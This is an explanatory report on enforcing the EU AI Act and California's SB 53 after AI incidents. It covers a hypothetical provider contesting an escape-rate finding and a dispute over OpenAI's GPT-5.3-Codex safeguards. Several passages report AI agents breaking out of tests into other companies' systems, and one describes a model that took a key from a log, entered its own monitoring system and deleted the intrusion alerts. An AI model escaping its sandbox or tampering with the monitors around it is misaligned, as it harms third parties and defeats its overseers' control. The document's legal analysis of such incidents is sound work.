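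The November questions also covered which models had been involved and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

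Reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of these questions, but other companies had such incidents too. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing passwords (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. Doing so would give it few new ways to gather evidence, because the implementing regulation already lets it request documents and evaluate models without opening proceedings. It would mean that the Commission was considering a fine and would have to end the case with a formal decision, even if it found no violation.

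Some campaigners want the Commission to go faster. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. A later open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asks the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans. The requests so far have produced more declarations by providers about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding duties rest on such declarations, so the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power.

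### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The two companies may have a defence regardless of how well they tested, because the summer's incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. A recital repeats the exemption for product-oriented testing. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's guide to the Act, also says that research and development before release falls outside it.

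Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to wider attention in October. An unnamed Commission official told the broadcaster that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went slightly further in The New Indian Express, saying that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

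Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. Bot Mutiny quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. Four members of the European Parliament also believe the current rules don't cover research, testing or development, which they regard as a gap in the law. One of them, Benifei, helped write the Act and wants it to be strong, so his view is awkward for the Commission.

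According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. The comparison shows why people want a rule, but it doesn't help much in interpreting the wording of this one. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market or into service, and a break-in doesn't count as either. OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. Governments also regulate laboratories before anything escapes, with rules on filters, locks and staff training, whereas the official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase.

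The Commission could try several other arguments. One is that an agent's activity on another company's servers counts as "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) doesn't exempt. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data outside the laboratory, so an accident fits the definition badly.

Article 55 looks more promising because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a provider later releases the model, the Commission could examine whether the provider's risk assessment covered an escape during testing. The duty would then apply to a released model, which avoids most of the problem with the exemption. This wouldn't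 work for a model that never reaches the market, even if its tests were dangerous.

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. Apollo Research, an evaluation company whose co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the scientific panel, argues that the Act may apply once a developer deploys a system internally. A model that writes a developer's code every day might then fall under the Act before any customer uses it. But this argument doesn't clearly cover an agent that escaped during a security test if the developer had used the model only in tests.

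The exemption applies only to what happens before a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't cover a test of a model already on sale in the EU. The answers to the November question about which models were involved could therefore settle the dispute for some of the incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission's fining powers began on 2 August, although the duties had applied since August 2025. The implementing regulation allows fines for conduct up to five years old and makes no exception for the year before the powers started, but OpenAI could still argue that the Commission may not use a new power to punish an earlier breach.

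The same doubts affect Article 5(3). The Commission can use it to keep a model off the market only if the evidence points to an infringement. If the Act doesn't apply during testing, it is hard to see how a provider could infringe most of its safety duties before release. The Commission might have to wait until the model was on the market, even if the tests had already gone badly wrong.

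## How a provider contests the Commission's findings

Tarn, a hypothetical provider, sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Its safety framework promises extra safeguards if the model breaks into a protected test network in at least 20 percent of attempts. Tarn ran 50 attempts, counted 4 successes (8 percent) and released the model without the safeguards. The Commission then appointed an expert, who ran 100 attempts with better tools and counted 32 successes. In 14 of those, the model used a password that the expert's team had left in a file by mistake.

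The case depends on those 14 runs. The success rate is 32 percent if they count as successes, 18 percent if they count as failures, and 20.9 percent (18 out of 86) if the expert discards them. The Commission counts them as successes and suspects that Tarn breached the AI Act's requirement that providers of the most capable models reduce systemic risks.

### The written reply

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send Tarn its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before fining it. Tarn responds in writing, under the European Commission's implementing regulation. The Commission sets the deadline, which must allow at least 21 days, and may ignore anything that arrives later. PPC Land (2026) reported that the March 2026 draft of the regulation had a minimum of 14 days. Tarn can ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons,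 and the Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The reply can be at most 50 pages. The regulation's annex sets the font size, the margins and a maximum of 4,700 characters per page, which leaves room for well over 30,000 words. Attachments don't count towards the limit if they are proportionate and serve only as evidence, so Tarn can attach its logs, but its arguments must fit within the 50 pages.

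The three-week deadline will probably cause more trouble than the page limit. Tarn could rescore existing runs in that time, but it would hardly have time to find out what the expert did, rebuild the expert's network, run several hundred new attempts and check the logs.

### Who sees which documents

Tarn can't see the Commission's file until it has received the preliminary findings, and then it has to request access. The regulation doesn't delay the start of the 21-day period until the documents arrive. Tarn's access depends on the document and on who will read it.

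| Document on the file | Tarn's own staff | Tarn's named outside lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's report, which the findings mention | Yes, without business secrets | Yes, normally in full |
| Logs of the runs, which the findings don't mention | Only with special permission | Yes, normally in full |
| A competitor's confidential test results, which the findings mention | Yes, without business secrets | Yes, normally in full |
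| Officials' emails about how to score the 14 runs | No | No |
| The scientific panel's internal discussion of the test | No | No |

The outside readers can't be Tarn's employees, and Tarn has to give the Commission their names in advance. They may not pass on what they read, and the Commission can make them read it on its own premises. Any of them who goes to work for Tarn or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. If full access would cause disproportionate delay, the Commission can give Tarn redacted documents instead.

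These rules protect other companies' secrets, but they also keep the logs from Tarn's own engineers, who are most likely to see what went wrong in a run. Suppose the expert's report doesn't mention the leftover password, and an outside specialist discovers it in the logs. She has one week from getting access to find the problem and request a version that Tarn's staff may read. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when Tarn can't properly defend itself without the document. The logs of the 14 runs ought to qualify.

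The file also may not contain everything Tarn needs. The regulation gives access to "documents" but doesn't specify whether these include the expert's harness or the test network. If the expert kept the raw logs and sent the Commission only a report, the logs may not be on the file. Tarn may have no logs of its own if it had to switch off logging for the evaluation.

The Commission has a sensible reason to keep its internal documents secret, because officials would write less frankly if they expected the company to read their emails. But secrecy also means that Tarn might never learn of it if a member of the scientific panel warned that the leftover password had spoiled the test. The regulation allows the Commission to disclose and use internal information when it needs it to prove an infringement, but has no matching rule for internal information that would help the provider. A court might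 later order the Commission to produce such a document, but Tarn would first have to give the judges some reason to think it existed.

### No oral hearing

The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, so Tarn has no right to question the expert in person. In EU competition cases, by contrast, a company that receives a statement of objections (the equivalent of preliminary findings) has the right to an oral hearing if it asks for one, according to the European Commission's guidance. A hearing officer organises and runs the hearing "in full independence", under a decision by the European Commission (2011).

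The Commission created the post of hearing officer in 1982. In a 1994 decision, it explained that an independent person with experience in competition matters would help make the proceedings more objective, transparent and efficient (European Commission, 1994). According to the European Commission's *Interim report and right to make observations*, the hearing officer also reports to the responsible commissioner on whether the company saw the right documents and had enough time to reply, and can comment separately on whether the proceedings are impartial. Tarn may well have complaints about all of these matters, but the AI regulation gives it no independent officer to take them to.

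A hearing officer is not a judge and doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. The Commission also chooses its own hearing officers (European Commission, *Role, appointment and duties of the hearing officer*). Still, Albers and Williams (2010) describe oral hearings as a check and balance. Both had been hearing officers, so they knew how the role worked but also had some reason to think well of it.

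A hearing could be useful in Tarn's case because Tarn's specialist could ask the expert why the password was there and whether the model had tried other ways in before finding it. The expert would have to answer in front of officials who hadn't worked on the case. In a written procedure, the Commission can more easily answer the convenient questions at length and the others briefly.

The regulation's preamble justifies the written procedure as a way to reconcile efficiency with the right to be heard. Speed matters because a model may be out of date within a year. Some technical disputes are also easier to handle in writing, since nobody can check 100 runs in an afternoon. But a one-day hearing about the 14 disputed runs would cost little compared with the evaluation, and nothing in the regulation prevents the Commission from offering one.

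### The same authority investigates and decides

After receiving the reply, the Commission decides whether Tarn broke the law and how much Tarn should pay. The Commission has already chosen the expert, ordered the test and written the preliminary findings. It has the same combination of roles in EU competition law, where *Law, Policy, Expertise* describes it as both "prosecutor" and "judge".

This has advantages in a technical case. Officials who have worked with a model for months know which results are surprising, and they can order another test when a result is ambiguous. If Tarn points out the leftover password, the Commission can have the expert delete the file and repeat the 100 attempts. The Commission's engineers can also use what they learn from Tarn's case in the next one, whereas a judge may see only one such case in a career.

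The main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Officials who already think Tarn was careless will find it natural to count the 14 runs, since a real attacker would also use a password left exposed. Officials who had started from Tarn's 8 percent might find it just as natural to call the password a flaw in the test. Both groups could be acting honestly. Officials might also feel that repeating the test would mean admitting a mistake, which is hard in one of the first cases under a new law.

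The investigators don't decide the case alone. An outside expert ran the test, other Commission departments can comment on the draft decision, and the commissioners are responsible for adopting it. These checks should catch a badly reasoned draft, but they may miss a flaw in the test itself, because commissioners are unlikely to read run logs and the expert who ran the test isn't neutral about its quality. In competition cases, the Commission has also used panels of officials from outside the investigating team to look for weaknesses in a draft. The AI Office could do the same at little expense, but it would need engineers who hadn't worked on the case, and it has few engineers.

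The other reply is that a court can correct the Commission. *Law, Policy, Expertise* explains that full court review of law and facts is considered indispensable in competition cases because the Commission has both roles. How much this should reassure Tarn depends on how fully judges review technical findings in practice.

Tarn may not need to go to court. If its reply persuades the Commission that there are no grounds for a fine, the Commission must close the proceedings by a formal decision. If another company's complaint started the case, that company can comment before the Commission closes it.

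The Commission can reopen a closed case. The regulation's examples of when it may do so include a provider that gave incorrect or misleading information, measures that turned out not to work, and a significant change in the systemic risk from the model. Suppose the Commission accepts the 18 percent score and closes the case, and six months later an outside group gets the same model to 40 percent with better tools. The Commission could probably argue that the risk has changed, because people can now do more damage with the model. PPC Land describes a closure decision as ongoing uncertainty rather than a clean bill of health. That is unpleasant for Tarn, but it seems right because people keep discovering what a model can do after its release.

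### What Tarn can take to court

If the Commission fines Tarn, Tarn has a little over two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision. The loser can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, so the General Court is normally the last to examine the facts.

Tarn probably can't sue over the preliminary findings, because EU courts treat such documents as a step towards a decision. It could have challenged the earlier decision that demanded access to its model. The EU courts can review all Commission decisions under the AI Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. But suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so Tarn would have had to hand over the model in the meantime unless a judge ordered otherwise. PPC Land reports that when the Commission consulted on the draft, the Dutch business association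 AI & Partners objected that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before complying.

EU judges review the Commission's findings without running their own tests of a product. On complex technical questions, they leave the Commission a margin of discretion and look for a "manifest error of assessment", which roughly means a mistake serious enough to make the conclusion implausible. They also check whether the Commission followed procedure, gave reasons and got the law right.

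In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that, despite this margin, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. They must also check whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions. The Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles because it predicted harm to competition.

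For Tarn, accuracy depends on whether the logs show 32 break-ins. The score would be unreliable if a second set of runs gave a very different result, and inconsistent if the expert had counted one run with the leftover password as a success and another as a failure. The evidence would be incomplete if the decision ignored Tarn's own 50 attempts. Even a score with none of these flaws might not support the conclusion, for example if the test network was so weak that breaking into it proved little about protected networks.

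### Ignoring a problem and weighing it differently

Judges still have to decide how closely they can review scientific findings. In 2025, the EU courts faced this question in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The European Commission had classified some titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The classification relied on a study that was informative only if the particles hadn't overloaded the lungs. An expert committee of the EU's chemicals agency estimated the load from the density of single particles. But the particles tend to clump together, and clumps are less dense and fill more of the lung.

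The General Court annulled the classification in 2022. On appeal, the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had overstepped its role, because choosing the right density requires a scientific assessment that is not for judges to make. But the Court of Justice still upheld the annulment, because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) summarises the ruling.

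*Titanium dioxide*, by the law firm ALTIUS, concludes that courts may check whether an authority ignored something that could have made its decision implausible. If the Commission's decision against Tarn never mentions the leftover password, Tarn has a good chance of winning. If the decision discusses the password and explains that real attackers use leftover passwords too, the judges will probably accept the 32 percent figure, even if they would have scored the runs differently.

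Tarn's 50 pages matter even if they don't change the Commission's mind, because the Commission has to address each flaw Tarn raises when it writes its decision. Raising the password early, instead of saving it for court, gives the Commission a chance to repair the decision. But repairing it properly would mean repeating the test, which Tarn should want if it believes its own score.

The ruling has critics on both sides. The consumer group foodwatch calls it contradictory in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* and fears that it will encourage industry to challenge more safety classifications. Bailleux thinks the Court was too timid and relied on conceptual distinctions because it was reluctant to review scientific errors openly. He has a point, since judges can't call clumping a relevant factor without making some scientific judgment. Such distinctions still matter in practice,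 because a judge can see that a decision doesn't address an objection without being able to work out the right density or score.

Scholars of competition law have argued for years about how much deference the Commission gets in practice. *«Il n'y a pas de lois, il n'y a que des circonstances»* suggests that in merger cases the Commission may get deference on complex assessments even where the courts are supposed to review everything. Kalintiri argues that complex assessments vary in kind and that the manifest-error test isn't a fixed formula. That argument fits AI evaluations well. Whether the model used the password in a particular run is a plain fact that a judge can check in the log. How to score the run is a technical choice, and what Tarn's safety framework means by a "protected" network is partly a question of interpretation. A good lawyer for Tarn would try to present as much of the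 dispute as possible as a matter of plain fact or law.

### When the Commission changes the calculation or departs from advice

Tarn might have its strongest case if the Commission changes its calculation after reading Tarn's reply. Suppose the Commission accepts that the 14 runs shouldn't count as successes. It discards them, gets 20.9 percent, which is still above 20, and fines Tarn without showing it the new calculation.

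The Commission lost a case over a very similar issue after it blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its competitor TNT in January 2013. It had relied on a statistical model that predicted higher prices, but the final version differed considerably from the one UPS had seen. PYMNTS's *The European Court of Justice's Judgment In Case C-265/17 P* explains that the Commission had changed one of the variables used to estimate how losing a competitor affects prices. According to the National Law Review, the Commission settled on the final version more than two months before its decision, so it had time to show UPS the change.

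The courts annulled the decision. UPS only had to show that it had lost even a slight chance to defend itself better (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice confirms that the Commission's decision prohibiting the acquisition*, 2019), not that the Commission would otherwise have decided differently.

Tarn could easily meet that standard. It could have pointed out that 18 successes in 86 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 14 to 31 percent, so the evidence that the model crosses the threshold is weak. It could also have argued that some of the discarded runs would have failed without the password. The UPS case was about a merger, but the Court also based its reasoning on the general right to good administration, which should apply to AI cases too. A change of harness or scoring rule would probably need the same treatment. The AI regulation doesn't describe a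 second round of comments, so the Commission would have to organise one itself.

The Commission might also disagree with its own expert. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the drug company Pfizer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. Denmark had warned that bacteria could develop resistance and pass it on to people, and the Commission had asked a scientific committee for its opinion, as *Precautionary Principle* recounts. The committee didn't think the evidence justified a ban, but the EU imposed one anyway. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP's summary. It accepted that EU institutions may depart from scientific advice, but required them to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the advice.

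If Tarn's expert had recommended the 18 percent score, the Commission could still use 32 percent, but it would need a serious technical argument. This requirement protects Tarn only if Tarn knows about the advice. Tarn would see the expert's report if the preliminary findings mention it, but it has no right to see the scientific panel's internal documents.

*Pfizer* was also about a precaution. The EU could ban the antibiotic while scientists were still uncertain about the danger, because waiting might have been worse. The same reasoning could support keeping a model off the market because of a doubtful score, but it is much less convincing as a reason to punish a company for past conduct.

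### How sure the Commission has to be

The Commission has to prove the infringement, but the AI Act's article on fines doesn't set a standard of proof. The Court of Justice clarified the standard for mergers in *CK Telecoms* (2023), a case about two British mobile-phone operators. The General Court had required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm to competition. The Court of Justice rejected this and held that "more likely than not" is enough, according to Noerr's *European Court of Justice backs up European Commission's tough approach to EU*. It added that a complex theory of harm doesn't by itself change the standard, as Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment* (2023) reports. The requirements from the earlier *Tetra Laval* case still apply, in the view of Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023).

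In a merger case, though, the Commission is predicting the merger's effects, not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. When it fines a cartel, the EU courts presume the company innocent and give it the benefit of the doubt. A fine under the AI Act looks more like a cartel fine. If the courts treat it as one, a score of 20.9 percent would be a weak basis for fining Tarn, while 32 percent would be a much safer one if the scoring rule survives challenge.

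### The amount of the fine

Judges have more power over the fine than over the technical finding. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Suppose the Commission fined Tarn €200 million for an intentional breach. The judges might accept the 32 percent figure but conclude that Tarn had honestly relied on a poor test, which would make the breach negligent. They could then cut the fine to €120 million without sending the case back. They could also raise it, so Tarn takes a small risk by suing.

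In competition cases, the courts use their unlimited jurisdiction only to set the amount of the fine, and they review the infringement itself in the ordinary way. This power therefore wouldn't let them rescore the 14 runs. It also doesn't cover a demand to withdraw the model from the market, which could cost Tarn far more than the fine.

Tests run after the decision probably won't help Tarn much, because EU courts generally judge a decision on the evidence the Commission had. Court cases are also slow. UPS waited six years from the Commission's decision to the final ruling, and the titanium dioxide manufacturers waited more than five. Tarn's model would probably be obsolete long before a final ruling. And if Tarn won because the Commission had hidden the new calculation, the Commission could show Tarn the calculation, hear its comments and fine it again for the same conduct. The implementing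 regulation suspends the time limit for fines while a case is in court.

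## The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. The group and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and deals with "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

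A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it defines capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public does not receive these reports. The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a model that has been stolen or is out of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and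 happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. A good-faith clause exempts statements that were honest and reasonable under the circumstances. The clause covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it has still broken the law.

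Under SB 53, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A watchdog group can complain, but it can't sue the developer under the law. The maximum penalty is far lower than the fines the AI Act allows.

SB 53 gives no state agency the power to test a model or to approve one before release. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by LegiPlex, but the final law doesn't. Until the attorney general sues and can seek access to a model through discovery, the state depends mostly on tests that the developer chose to run or allow.

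### The accusation and the reply

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its safety framework. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out the ability and applied the High rating as a precaution.

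The Midas Project, a small AI watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating requires. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving people or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI did have safeguards against malicious customers. It had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

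OpenAI came close to conceding that the misalignment safeguards weren't ready. It monitored its own staff's use of the model, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it couldn't stop an action in progress. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on internal use, the document in which it has to justify its protections.

OpenAI said the requirement didn't apply yet because it covers only models that combine High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. The safety framework in question, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

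This leaves two disputed questions, one about the framework's meaning and one about the model's ability.

| When the framework requires the safeguards | If the model lacked long-range autonomy | If the model had it |
|---|---|---|
| For every model rated High in cybersecurity | Probably a breach | Breach |
| Only if the model also has long-range autonomy | No breach | Breach |

OpenAI therefore has to be right about both, while its critics need to be right about only one.

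### What the framework means

The disputed wording is in a table with separate columns for capability thresholds, associated risks, and safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity ability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, which describes the risk that such a model might get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and so undermine the company's control over every other risk.

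The critics rely on the safeguards column. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He isn't neutral, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Encode as a sponsor of SB 53. In his blog post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz also found the passage unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework.

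OpenAI can answer that the columns should be read together. Under the framework, staff choose safeguards by first identifying how the associated risk could become real. If the risk requires autonomy, safeguards against it are useless for a model without autonomy. The column's heading also calls its contents "guidelines", although most entries begin with "Require".

Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. It lists the kinds of claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the danger from a misaligned model, and one of them is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that the safeguards requirement applies even to models without autonomy, and that OpenAI can satisfy it by documenting the lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI would then have to make a proper case that the model was incapable, whereas on its own reading it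 doesn't have to do anything until somebody finds that the model is capable.

A separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Taken literally, this supports the Midas Project. But the entry describes a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could say that it applies only to models with that ability.

On the wording alone, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as a policy, but OpenAI didn't write the condition into the safeguards column. It explained its "intended meaning" in the system card on the day of the launch and promised to make future versions of the framework more explicit. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model.

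A judge might find this hard to decide. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to interpret laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would help it. A safety framework under SB 53 is a bit like both a contract and a penal law, because a company writes the text and the state punishes violations of it.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

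If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on what GPT-5.3-Codex could do. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts. OpenAI used proxy evaluations, which test something related to the ability in question, because, as it admits in the system card, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for it.

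The system card contains evidence for both sides:

| Test | Result | What it suggests about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated networks, which require attacks with many steps | Solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" |
| CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular | Solved none | The model couldn't plan and finish a realistic attack |
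| Work by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Made progress over tens of hours of analysis | The model could keep going for a long time, though experts were using it |

The Irregular result is probably OpenAI's best evidence, because the test is fairly close to the framework's definition. The simulated networks were easier than real ones because they lacked active defenders, and OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts.

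One test scenario is awkward for OpenAI, however. The model had to get past a system that detects intruders. It set off too many alerts, found a key left in a log, used the key to enter the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed to find another way through, and the results list the scenario as a failure. That score is reasonable for the intended task, but the disputed safeguards exist because a model might disable the monitoring around it, and this model did so in the test.

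OpenAI gave Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line, as an example of its proxies. Mowshowitz gives GPT-5.3-Codex's score as 77.3 percent, up from 64 percent for its predecessor. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether 77.3 percent is high enough to be worrying. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is weak evidence too, because a model can beat all its rivals and still be unable to carry out a cyberattack on its own.

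Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated the lack of demonstrated autonomy as enough to conclude that the model didn't have it. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading of the framework.

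But the attorney general couldn't win just by showing that OpenAI had been inconsistent. The framework leaves these decisions to "holistic judgment" and doesn't require OpenAI to assume that a model has an ability whenever there is doubt. The state would have to use old, conflicting test results to prove that the model more likely than not had long-range autonomy. It could try to run a better test on the same model, but would first have to persuade a judge that the test measured long-range autonomy as the term is used in OpenAI's framework. So the attorney general would probably do better to focus on the wording.

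### One company in every role

OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests, judged the results, and then interpreted the rule. Its framework gives most of this work to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Apollo Research tested the model for sabotage and deception. Like the other outside testers, Irregular and the government, it supplied evidence to OpenAI but had no vote on whether the model needed the missing safeguards.

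Every company has to interpret the laws it follows, at least until a regulator or court disagrees. But OpenAI also wrote the text it is interpreting, so it can appeal to an intention that nobody outside the company knew about. And because no outside body defined long-range autonomy or set a passing score, a critic can't simply repeat the test and show that OpenAI got the answer wrong.

The arrangement also rewards vague promises. OpenAI was accused because its framework contained a fairly specific requirement and its system card disclosed the weak monitoring. A developer that promised only "appropriate" safeguards and published less would have been harder to accuse. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, worries that SB 53 punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest. He also doubts the punishment matters much, since he wouldn't delay a release by even a day to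 avoid a few million dollars in fines.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, has a fair reply to the point about good commitments. SB 53 lets a company adopt almost any plan it likes and change it when necessary, so requiring the company to follow its plan is a modest demand. OpenAI could have published an amended framework before the launch and explained why it was dropping or narrowing the requirement. It would have had to defend the change in public, which seems to be how the law is supposed to work.

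### What has happened since

The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again that July but didn't report any decision on the complaint.

By then, OpenAI had introduced a second framework for its legal obligations, which it announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53, and it also covers the EU's code of practice for AI models. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, partly for practices that go beyond the law. This change may explain why Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. In the February reply she reported, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework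 and didn't claim that the document fell outside SB 53.

The new framework repeats the old definition of High cybersecurity ability almost word for word, but doesn't require the disputed safeguards for models that reach it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures suited to the model and how people will use it. The framework has separate levels for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the new document, since it also needed one for Europe. But anyone repeating the Midas Project's complaint about a newer model could no longer rely on the same sentence.

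The change also matters for the highest danger level. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several safety experts argued that the models had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached that level, though he admitted that the definition was vague about how severe the exploited flaws had to be. The new framework keeps the definition but does not explicitly require OpenAI to halt. Instead, a model may be approved for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. California therefore probably cannot enforce the stricter promise to halt.

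Johnston also returned to his February complaint. The models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently over a weekend, so he asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was hard to deny. The attack makes the confidence placed in proxy tests in February seem less justified, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because the attackers were newer models.

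The break-in didn't trigger SB 53's reporting duty either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be slightly narrower, since OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. But the state would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but didn't think the work was finished.

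On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session was in its final days and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Calvin welcomed the proposal to cover models before release. But as The Next Web describes it, the proposal wouldn't give the state a right to test models, and companies would still interpret their own safety frameworks.

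## California's investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What happened at Hugging Face

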